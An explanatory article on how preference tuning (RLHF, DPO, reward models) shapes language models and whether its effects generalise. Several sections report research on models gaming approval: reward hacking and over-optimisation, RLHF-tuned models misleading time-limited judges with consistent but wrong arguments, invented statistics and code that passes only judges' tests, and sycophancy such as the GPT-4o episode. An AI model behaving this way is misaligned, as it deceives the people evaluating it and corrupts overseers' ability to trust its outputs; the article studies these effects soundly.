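# Whether preference-based fine-tuning gives language models understanding or only skill in the areas it covers

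## What preference tuning is and what the dispute is about

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it once the model can already write fluent text, and it helps turn the model into an assistant like ChatGPT. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers pay people, called labellers, to make these judgements.

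People disagree about how far the effects of preference tuning extend. Some think it fixes only the faults that somebody has worked on, one at a time. Others think it also changes how the model handles requests that nobody prepared for, because the training acts on the whole model rather than on a list of topics. The labellers' choices affect the finished model fairly indirectly, and much of the disagreement is about the steps in between.

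### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, developers set the weights by having the model predict the next token across a vast body of writing, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly named George W. Bush, but Llama 3.1 405B Base went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar, while Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

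Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of example answers. Labellers wrote most of the early examples, but other models now write many of them. After SFT, the model answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions.

The next step is to collect comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a tuned version of its GPT-3 model and a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 33,000 for comparisons. For each comparison prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36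 pairs. The last stage used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. The labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose a user writes "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking", a request Lambert uses to illustrate style. The fine-tuned model answers twice, and the answers differ because it picks each token partly at random. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. A labeller picks the second.

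In the simplest set-up, the dataset contains only the prompt, the two answers and a label showing which one the labeller preferred. The labeller may have preferred it for its warmth, its more specific advice or just its extra length, but the label does not record the reason.

The pair then helps train a reward model, a separate network that is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with its last layer changed so that it outputs one number instead of text. Training adjusts its weights so that the warm answer scores higher than the blunt one. Each pair changes the weights only slightly, but after tens of thousands of pairs the reward model can score any answer, including answers to prompts that no labeller has seen, as the next stage requires.

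The next step trains the language model itself. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. A penalty for differing from the fine-tuned model keeps the changes small. This cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. In this setting, the language model is called the policy, meaning the set of probabilities over answers that the algorithm adjusts.

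The labeller's choice slightly altered a scoring model, without anyone writing a rule about presentations. Training with that scoring model then altered weights that also produce recipes, translations and computer code. The procedure does not determine in advance whether those other outputs get better, get worse or stay much the same.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) contrasts SFT, which copies behaviour that people approve of without any account of why they approve, with RLHF, which tries to recover the objective behind people's choices and then trains the model towards it. The difference matters for the dispute because a correctly recovered objective should apply to new requests too, although any error in recovering it also applies to them.

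### Where the judgement comes from

RLHF fits a reward model to labellers' choices and trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same choices without a reward model, adjusting the language model directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

AI feedback replaces the human labeller with another language model. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model chooses the answer that better fits a principle drawn from a written list. Much of the appeal of AI feedback is that it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs a dollar or more, and one from a leading model less than a cent.

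Training on verifiable rewards uses no preferences. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a study of what this training does to a model's weights, defines it as replacing subjective human judgements with signals that a machine can check. For example, a machine can check whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests.

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement. This division is somewhat too simple, since Lambert reports that learning from preferences alone also improves mathematical reasoning and coding.

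Current models get several of these training methods together. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT on ideal answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, traces a shift in reinforcement learning from preferences towards verifiable rewards and feedback from the environments in which models act. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training two separate models, one for reasoning and long tasks with tools and one for alignment, and then training a single model on guidance from both.

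When a commercial assistant improves from one year to the next, preference tuning is one of several possible causes. Measuring how much it contributed requires an experiment that varies the tuning and holds everything else fixed.

### Distribution shift and transfer

Two terms from machine learning make the disagreement more precise. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives later. Transfer is a change in performance or behaviour on tasks that the training did not cover, and it may or may not occur when the inputs shift.

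More than 96% of InstructGPT's tuning data was in English and very little of it concerned computer code, so requests in other languages or about code were a distribution shift. Ouyang and colleagues tried such requests and found that the tuned model could summarise code and answer questions about it, and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 usually did not follow instructions in these areas. This looks like transfer, but the tests were informal, and GPT-3 could also do these tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully enough. The tendency to follow instructions may have carried over, rather than any skill with code.

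Transfer can also do harm. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that feedback from labellers always covers only a small share of possible requests, so a reward model will give wrong scores to some inputs unlike those in its training data. The language model then learns from these errors just as it learns from correct scores.

### The patching claim

*Verify, Then Trust*, an October 2025 Mind Matters article by the engineer Robert J. Marks, clearly states the popular sceptical position. Marks grants that language models have made giant strides, but he credits "programmers behind the curtain putting Band-Aids on the faults" rather than the models. He doubts there will ever be enough of these fixes.

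One of Marks's examples is a riddle: "John's mother had three children. Their names were Snap, Crackle and…?" Models used to answer "Pop", after the cartoon characters on a cereal box. They now give the right answer, John. In another example, from 2024, Marks asked ChatGPT for a picture of a woman with no teeth driving a red Ferrari, with no elephants anywhere. The picture had four elephants, and the woman had all her teeth. The same request in 2025 produced no elephants, but the woman still had teeth. Marks concludes that programmers had patched the elephant error but had not yet fixed the teeth.

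This picture has some basis, since developers repeatedly return to their models to fix particular faults. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely run the preference pipeline only once; they keep updating the preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models. Lambert mentions developers who "patch behaviors" with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

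But Marks infers a patch each time because the error went away, and errors can go away for many reasons. A labeller may have corrected that exact question. The riddle and its answer may have spread across the web and into the next round of pretraining. The newer model may simply be better at riddles or drawing. His elephant pictures are consistent with a narrow patch, but equally consistent with an image generator that has become better at leaving things out and is still unreliable at it. One picture from each year isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

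The disappearance of a fault reveals little about how it was fixed. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. People at OpenAI did intervene, as Marks would expect, but neither step required new labels. A user who saw only that the flattery had stopped could not have distinguished either step from retraining.

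New variants of the question would be a better test. "Priya's father had four children. Their names were North, South, East and…?" has the same trap in different wording. If a newer model gets the cereal riddle right but the compass one wrong, the most likely explanation is a patch. If it beats the older model across a batch of new variants, a stored answer to one riddle can't be the reason. Lambert warns that poor results on reworded questions do not prove that a model trained on the originals, since they may only reflect training on a particular format. Good results could still come from training on hundreds of similar riddles, so the variants have to move steadily further from anything the developers are likely to have covered.

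Marks has a separate explanation for mathematics. He supposes that programmers wrote their own calculating software and that a "mixture of experts" passes each question to the right program. This confuses two mechanisms. A model can call outside software by writing a request that a program runs, and the result goes back into the text. In a mixture of experts, a learned router sends each token through some of several blocks of weights inside the same model, and programmers do not write those blocks to do arithmetic.

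### The case from shared weights

The opposing view starts from the fact that the model uses the same weights for every task, and nothing in training confines a change to the subject of the examples. Preference tuning also relies on judgements of whole answers, and it pushes the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones. Lambert holds that, for reasons like these, it generalises across domains far better than SFT does.

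This sharing caused a problem for engineers working on a Korean model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model's reasoning on verifiable rewards and then applying RLHF, after which the reasoning got slightly worse. Mixing both kinds of training in every batch preserved the gains from each. The RLHF prompts included some reasoning tasks, so the two kinds of training did not cover entirely separate subjects, but training for what people like had still disturbed an ability that came from a different kind of reward. The flattery episode suggests something similar. OpenAI suspected that a new reward signal, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had helped make the model more inclined to agree in general, though the same update included several other changes.

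Both cases are evidence against the idea that tuning changes only what people have labelled. They are much weaker evidence that tuning spreads competence, because the changes that spread in both cases were harmful.

### Four questions

People in this dispute usually treat four questions as one, but a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

1. Do the gains reach areas that the training did not cover? If Marks is right, they mostly do not. Broad ability in a finished model won't settle this, since a laboratory could also reach it by adding skills one at a time.

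2. Does tuning create abilities, or does it elicit them, that is, make the model use abilities it already had? *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) sides with elicitation, citing a growing body of experiments in which post-training mainly strengthened existing capabilities. Lambert thinks that view is likely to hold only for lighter post-training, and not for the leading models, where this stage now takes far more computing. Elicitation is compatible with wide reach: a little tuning could release a skill in fifty subjects without adding to any of them.

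3. Does conduct carry over? Politeness, honesty and the refusal of dangerous requests are dispositions more than skills, and a model that shows them in conversation may or may not show them when it is running software on somebody's behalf.

4. Is the result understanding? The economist Gary Smith argues that it is not. Measurements of transfer bear on this question without deciding it, because people who agree on every test score can still disagree about what a model would have to do, or what would have to be going on inside it, to deserve the word.

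## What a reward model learns from labellers' choices

In RLHF, the labellers' choices affect the language model only through the reward model's scores, so how far preference tuning generalises beyond the areas it covers depends partly on the reward model.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry worked out how to rank things from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score, written r, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

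P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the warm reply to the panicking presenter scores 1.5 and the blunt one scores 0.5, the gap is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller picks the warm reply about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

The predicted chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, as does any other pair one point apart, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

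Training lowers a penalty on each pair, usually −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picks the warm reply and 1.31 if they pick the blunt one. The second label pushes the two scores about 2.7 times as hard. Labels to which the model gave a low probability change it most, whether the labeller noticed something subtle or clicked the wrong button.

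The fitted scores are the same whether the 73% comes from one labeller who wavers or from a hundred firm labellers, 73 of whom agree.

### Length or correctness

Suppose every training pair contains a long, correct answer and a short, wrong one, and labellers choose the long, correct one 73% of the time. A reward model can match that figure by giving one point for length, one point for correctness, or half a point for each.

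| What the reward model pays for | Training pairs: chance it gives to the long, correct answer | New area: chance it gives to a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length only | 73% | 27% |
| Correctness only | 73% | 73% |
| Half a point for each | 73% | 50% |

All three reward models fit the training data equally well, and another million pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. Their scores differ only in an area where the correct answer happens to be short. There the first reward model scores the wrong answer higher, and a language model trained on its scores learns to pad its answers. Since the data don't favour any of the three, the outcome depends on which feature the network learns most easily, and length is very easy to learn.

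Real data are less extreme than this, but they also push reward models towards favouring longer answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes as the labels. They separated the test pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer from those in which voters had preferred the shorter one. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on the first group and 57% on the second. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose slowly for the rest of the run. The models' predictions also followed length more closely than the votes did, though this excess shrank with more data and larger models. The votes contained enough counterexamples to weaken the models' reliance on length, but it took a great many of them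 to do so.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a theorem that relies on a feature-coverage condition. They describe each answer by a list of numbers, its features, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. As the policy answers the training prompts, the features of its answers vary in some directions and not in others. The condition requires that the features of any possible answer to any prompt can be rebuilt from the directions that varied, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of training prompts.

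If the condition holds, the gap between the tuned policy and the best possible one shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, so quadrupling the prompts halves the gap. The rate does not get worse as the number of features grows. It also holds under realistic training with enough steps, about n² for gradient ascent on the full set of prompts and about n⁴ for the noisier version that uses one prompt at a time. Under a stronger condition, in which the features vary in every direction, training recovers the true weights exactly given enough prompts.

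The length example fails the coverage condition. If each answer is a pair of numbers, the first for "long" and the second for "correct", then every training answer is (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the features vary only along the diagonal. A short, correct answer is (0, 1). Its part along the diagonal is (½, ½), which leaves a remainder of (−½, ½). The length of that remainder stays at 0.71 however many prompts the developers add.

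The theorem's other assumptions are strong. It assumes fixed, bounded features, whereas a real network changes its features as it trains. The true rewards come with the prompts, so no labeller makes a mistake and no reward model has to be fitted. It also assumes that new prompts come from the same population as the training ones. Li and colleagues tested the results in small simulations, with 24 and 32 features, and they warn that the bounds may miss risks where people's preferences are not a simple weighted sum. The theorem says that if coverage is good, generalisation will be good. Marks and his opponents could both accept this and still disagree about whether labellers' prompts cover what matters in, say, tax advice.

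Coverage here means coverage of features rather than subjects. A labeller who has never judged an answer about tax may still have taught the reward model to prefer answers that address the question and don't contradict themselves. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained one reward model on 800,000 pairs from all of Stack Exchange and another on 800,000 pairs from its mathematics board alone. On a test of which chatbot answers ordinary users preferred, the first model agreed with the users 62.8% of the time and the second 62.9%. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning, they scored 84.4 and 83.3. A model trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit, which covers a far wider range of subjects, scored only 55.1% and 77.0 on the two tests.

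This result is evidence against the idea that preference data teach only the subjects they contain. The transfer from mathematics to chat was only partial, though, since 63% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Reward models away from their training data

Two kinds of distribution shift affect a reward model. The prompts can change, as when a reward model trained on chat scores answers to legal questions. The answers can also change while the prompts stay the same, either because a different language model wrote them or because the same language model has changed during tuning.

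Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured both, and compared ordinary reward models with the one hidden inside DPO. DPO fits no separate reward model, but the policy it produces implies one:

r(x, y) = β log [π_tuned(y | x) / π_start(y | x)]

The implicit score of answer y to prompt x is high if tuning made that answer much more probable, and the constant β sets the scale. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference data, using three language models with two to seven billion weights, and tested how often each picked the answer people preferred.

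The explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit one ahead in 52% of the experiments. Both lost accuracy on other datasets, where the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time. The implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The explicit model also did better when only the prompts changed, from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and when only the answers changed. The choice of reward model also affected a small language model tuned in repeated rounds of DPO, with one or the other reward model labelling new answers each round. After two rounds, the tuned model won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

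So the same labels can generalise to different extents depending on how the training stores them. However, a model with seven billion weights is small by present standards, and the experiment did not include code or reasoning tasks.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained a family of reasoning models in successive stages, beginning with RLHF. The reward model had 72 billion weights and learned from 82,000 preference pairs. When the developers ran RLHF on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, the reward model gave misleading scores that often made training unstable and sometimes made it collapse. They responded by taking the RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference data.

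They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, because automatic checks give more dependable rewards in those areas. In an early run that included mathematics, the model's score on AIME 2025, a test drawn from an American school competition, fell by 2%. A sceptic can fairly read these exclusions as a concession that experienced engineers did not trust a very large reward model with unfamiliar prompts, or with mathematics at all.

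Larger reward models did better, however. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights, and accuracy on RewardBench rose steadily with size, from 92.0 to 95.2. The larger models judged unfamiliar answers better and were less influenced by style. RLHF with the 72-billion-weight model produced scores on AIME 2025 about 3% higher than RLHF with the 7-billion one, but coding scores were almost the same.

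In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained reward models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights on the Stack Exchange votes and tracked their errors on three kinds of test, including adversarial and objective ones. In the adversarial tests, one answer reads well but contains a planted error, goes off topic or leaves something out. Errors on these tests fell steadily with more data at every model size. The objective tests have known right answers and cover subjects such as mathematics, code and science. As data grew, the smallest model did not improve on any of the objective tests, the 7-billion-weight model improved weakly on some and got worse on harder ones, and the 72-billion-weight model improved on all of them.

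The subjective tests, which are based on what particular people or GPT-4 preferred, showed no such trend. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style. Larger reward models gave less weight to length and formatting, while many of the judges were still influenced by both. After the researchers corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model mostly did better than the 7-billion one, but extra training data still did not help, and they do not explain why.

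Large reward models thus learned something general from forum votes about whether an answer is right, and much less about what a given person will like. The practical advantage may be smaller than the trend suggests. When the Nvidia engineers started a reward model from *WorldPM*'s, it led early in training, but a model with an ordinary starting point eventually overtook it, scoring 95.2 on RewardBench against 94.1.

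### Over-optimisation

Distribution shift of the second kind happens in every RLHF run, because tuning changes the answers. The reward model learned from answers that the language model wrote before tuning. As tuning goes on, the answers drift towards whatever scores well, and some of them score well only because the reward model overrates them. Over-optimisation means tuning a policy so far towards an imperfect score that real quality falls. Reward hacking means exploiting the errors in a score.

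Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic demonstration that a policy can be trained too far against a reward model. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model instead and treated its scores as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained the policy to raise a smaller model's score. That score kept rising as training went on, but the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

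They also found simple curves that fit the pattern. When they used one method, drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the resulting answers have moved from the original model's and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls as d increases further. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, which fits what Nvidia found three years later.

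Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, based a well-known criticism of RLHF on this weakness in August 2024. He asked readers to imagine training AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, the way developers train chatbots. Labellers would compare board positions, and the program would train to reach positions that the resulting reward model scored highly. Karpathy called such a reward model a "vibe check". He expected the program to fail, because a position that labellers like is not necessarily a winning one, and because the program would soon find absurd positions that happened to score well. The real AlphaGo could learn from the actual result of each game. Karpathy still thought RLHF was worth doing for chatbots, partly because people can judge a poem more easily than they can write one.

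The analogy captures the difference between a reward that measures success and one that predicts approval, but it is a weaker guide to how soon training breaks down, which depends on the quality of the reward model. With their 7-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia saw what Karpathy describes: the policy raised its score mainly by writing longer answers. They needed three remedies to keep training stable, including the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. These extended the useful part of the run from 350 steps to 950. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer lengths stayed much steadier and the team could drop all three remedies.

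The policy in that last run had only eight billion weights, so the reward model was nine times its size. A laboratory tuning its largest model can't easily arrange such a favourable ratio.

### Approval and correctness

Even a reward model that predicted labellers' choices perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. If labellers approve of some wrong answers, a language model trained with it can earn reward by giving more of those answers.

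Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in ordinary training. In their first task, the model was given a story of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. They ran RLHF once with a reward model fitted to judgements on this task and once with a general one fitted to chatbot users' preferences. The second task was programming. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people check programs by writing a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval.

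Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without being told which was which. The readers had three minutes for each question and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
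| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The wrong answers had become harder to catch, even though the judges spent as long on the tuned model's outputs as on the others, or slightly longer. Before RLHF, the model might begin by defending answer A and finish by defending B. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and in one case it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics that the judge found convincing. One program from the tuned model passed every test its judge wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but tended to fail the judge's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy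 rose and the model misled people far less often.

Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story. In their rerun of the original set-up, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, which is a reasonable strategy for a model that cannot find the answer.

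Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the stories. They tested only this one setting experimentally and did not repeat the part with human judges. They do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

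Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in its LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that laboratories with less computing power than the leading ones may well do the same. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because a person with three minutes cannot check a long document either.

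The reply is partly convincing as a description of hurried labelling. But it narrows the finding from "ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead" to "RLHF teaches models to mislead when the judge cannot see the evidence that would settle the question". The narrower finding makes the same point as the length example. A reward model without access to the story can respond to how plausible an argument sounds, but not to whether it is true. A general reward model with access to the story raised accuracy by 23 points on a reading task, which supports the case for wide reach.

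A model can also gain approval while losing correctness in a pipeline without such faults. After the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade*, one of the eight-billion-parameter models rose from 71.7 to 89.9 on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests. The same model fell from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia attribute the drop mainly to the similarity between their RLHF prompts and the test's prompts, and add that the qualities people like can conflict with strict instructions. A later training stage that used an automatic check raised the IFEval score above its level before RLHF.

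Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the best-known case in which the answer people approve of differs from the true one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined a published set of human preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people had chosen. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

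This too is partly a coverage problem. Users are right about most of what they mention, so in most pairs the agreeable answer is also the accurate one, and a reward model needs examples of confidently mistaken users to learn the difference. It also matters who judges the answers, because a user who clicks thumbs-up is the person being flattered, while a paid labeller is reading somebody else's conversation. Chandna and colleagues stress this distinction and note that the misleading behaviour seen in real products came from training on users' feedback. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this, since OpenAI suspected that its new training signal from users' clicks had contributed to the problem.

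### How good the labels are

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether labellers have real preferences at all, even mistaken ones. They draw on sixty years of opinion-survey research, which found that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that small changes of wording can reverse their answers.

In two datasets where people rate AI outputs or prompts from 0 to 100, the same person sometimes gave very different ratings to identical or very similar items. One person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, though the requests meant the same thing in different technical language. When one person rated two very similar items, the ratings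 differed by 15 points or more in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other.

Random inconsistency of this kind does limited harm. If a fifth of all labels are coin flips, an answer that people would otherwise prefer 73% of the time wins about 68% of the time. The reward model then scores the two answers closer together but, given enough pairs, still ranks them correctly. Inconsistency that leans one way is worse, because more data won't average it out. Ghafouri and colleagues found this in the harmfulness ratings. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

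These numbers are limited evidence because the analysis of differently worded prompts rests on only seven pairs, and a rating out of 100 is harder to give consistently than a choice between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they have not shown that removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Their case is strongest for contested judgements about harm or politics, and weak for judgements about whether a summary left out the main point.

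Developers reasonably reply that labels can be improved. *WorldPM*, by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, compared three sources of subjective judgements: visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site, GPT-4, and the trained labellers behind the HelpSteer2 dataset, who follow written guidelines and must reach some agreement. Correcting for length and formatting changed the results considerably for the visitors and GPT-4, but hardly at all for the trained labellers. Careful labelling therefore seems to remove much of the bias towards style, but it is expensive, and HelpSteer2 has only about 7,000 usable comparisons.

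Written criteria seem to help AI judges as well. Arena-Hard's judge is instructed to value helpful, relevant and concise answers and to reason before deciding. In another test, AlpacaEval, the judge is asked only which answer people would think best. In the same study, AlpacaEval's raw scores closely followed the length of the answers, while Arena-Hard's barely changed after a correction for style. The tests also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

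Developers can also build pairs that break a misleading link. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia had a stronger model answer a slightly altered, off-topic version of each prompt and paired the result with an on-topic answer from a weaker model. The more polished answer was therefore the wrong choice, so a reward model could not get these pairs right by rewarding polish. The length example lacked such pairs. But developers have to think of a shortcut before they can build pairs against it, which is as close as reward modelling comes to Marks's picture of programmers applying patches.

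Another weakness is that some labellers can't check the answer, and AI assistance can help them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used the same collection of long stories as Wen and colleagues, with human judges who could not read the story. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers and could support their arguments with quotations that a program had checked against the text. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. So people who lack the evidence can still give good labels if they are shown the relevant part. But Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

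## What tuning can add to a pretrained model

Even if the labels are good and the reward model scores every answer correctly, tuning starts from the probabilities that the language model already gives to its possible answers, raising some and lowering others. People who think that tuning only elicits existing abilities often cite this fact. Their argument can be stated exactly for an idealised version of RLHF.

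### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, π(y) the probability after tuning, and r(y) the reward. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average value of

r(y) − β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the average runs over the answers that the tuned policy writes. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Leaving β aside, statisticians call its average the KL divergence. It is zero when two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. A large β keeps the model close to where it started.

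The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Rewriting the rewards in terms of π* turns the average into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The policy has no influence on Z, so the most it can do is bring the divergence down to zero, and that means matching π*. (The reward hidden inside DPO is the same equation solved for r, without a term that is equal for all answers to a prompt.)

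Suppose a base model gives a correct answer 10% of the time, a plausible wrong one 30% of the time and something else 60% of the time. The rewards for these are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1.

| Answer | Before tuning | Reward | Before × exp(reward) | After dividing by Z = 2.154 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 10% | 2 | 0.739 | 34% |
| Plausible but wrong | 30% | 1 | 0.815 | 38% |
| Anything else | 60% | 0 | 0.600 | 28% |

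Tuning makes the correct answer more than three times as likely as it was before, but the plausible wrong answer is still more likely. This is because the wrong answer started with three times the correct answer's probability, and a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by only 2.7.

If the plausible wrong answer fools labellers, and they score it 2 and the correct answer 1, tuning slightly lowers the probability of the correct answer, to about 9%, and raises that of the wrong one to 72%. The model can still give the correct answer, as it could before tuning.

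An answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion and earns the top reward of 2 ends up at about three in a billion. This is the elicitation argument in its simplest form: tuning multiplies the probability an answer already has, so an extremely unlikely answer remains extremely unlikely.

### Where the argument runs out

The conclusion depends heavily on β. If the one-in-a-billion answer gets a reward of 2 and every other answer gets 0, the formula keeps its probability negligible when β is 1 but raises it to 33% when β is 0.1. Repeated rounds of tuning have the same effect as a small β. If each round starts from the result of the last and the rewards stay the same, the exponents add up, so ten rounds with β at 1 give the same result as one round with β at 0.1.

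The formula also describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from answers the model writes, perhaps eight per prompt, and the one-in-a-billion answer will almost never be among them. For very rare answers, this sampling problem matters more than the penalty.

Whether a solution is "rare" depends on the combined probability of all the texts that would solve the problem. The probability of a single text is a poor guide, because even an ordinary 500-token answer has a total probability of about one in 10²³ if the model gave every token a 90% chance.

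Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, so it can't be used to determine whether tuning carries over to areas outside the training set. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a step that was rewarded on easy problems can become more likely on a hard one that the model has never solved.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known statement of the elicitation view in *LIMA*, which reports an experiment with very little tuning. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

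"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples, without any preference data. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

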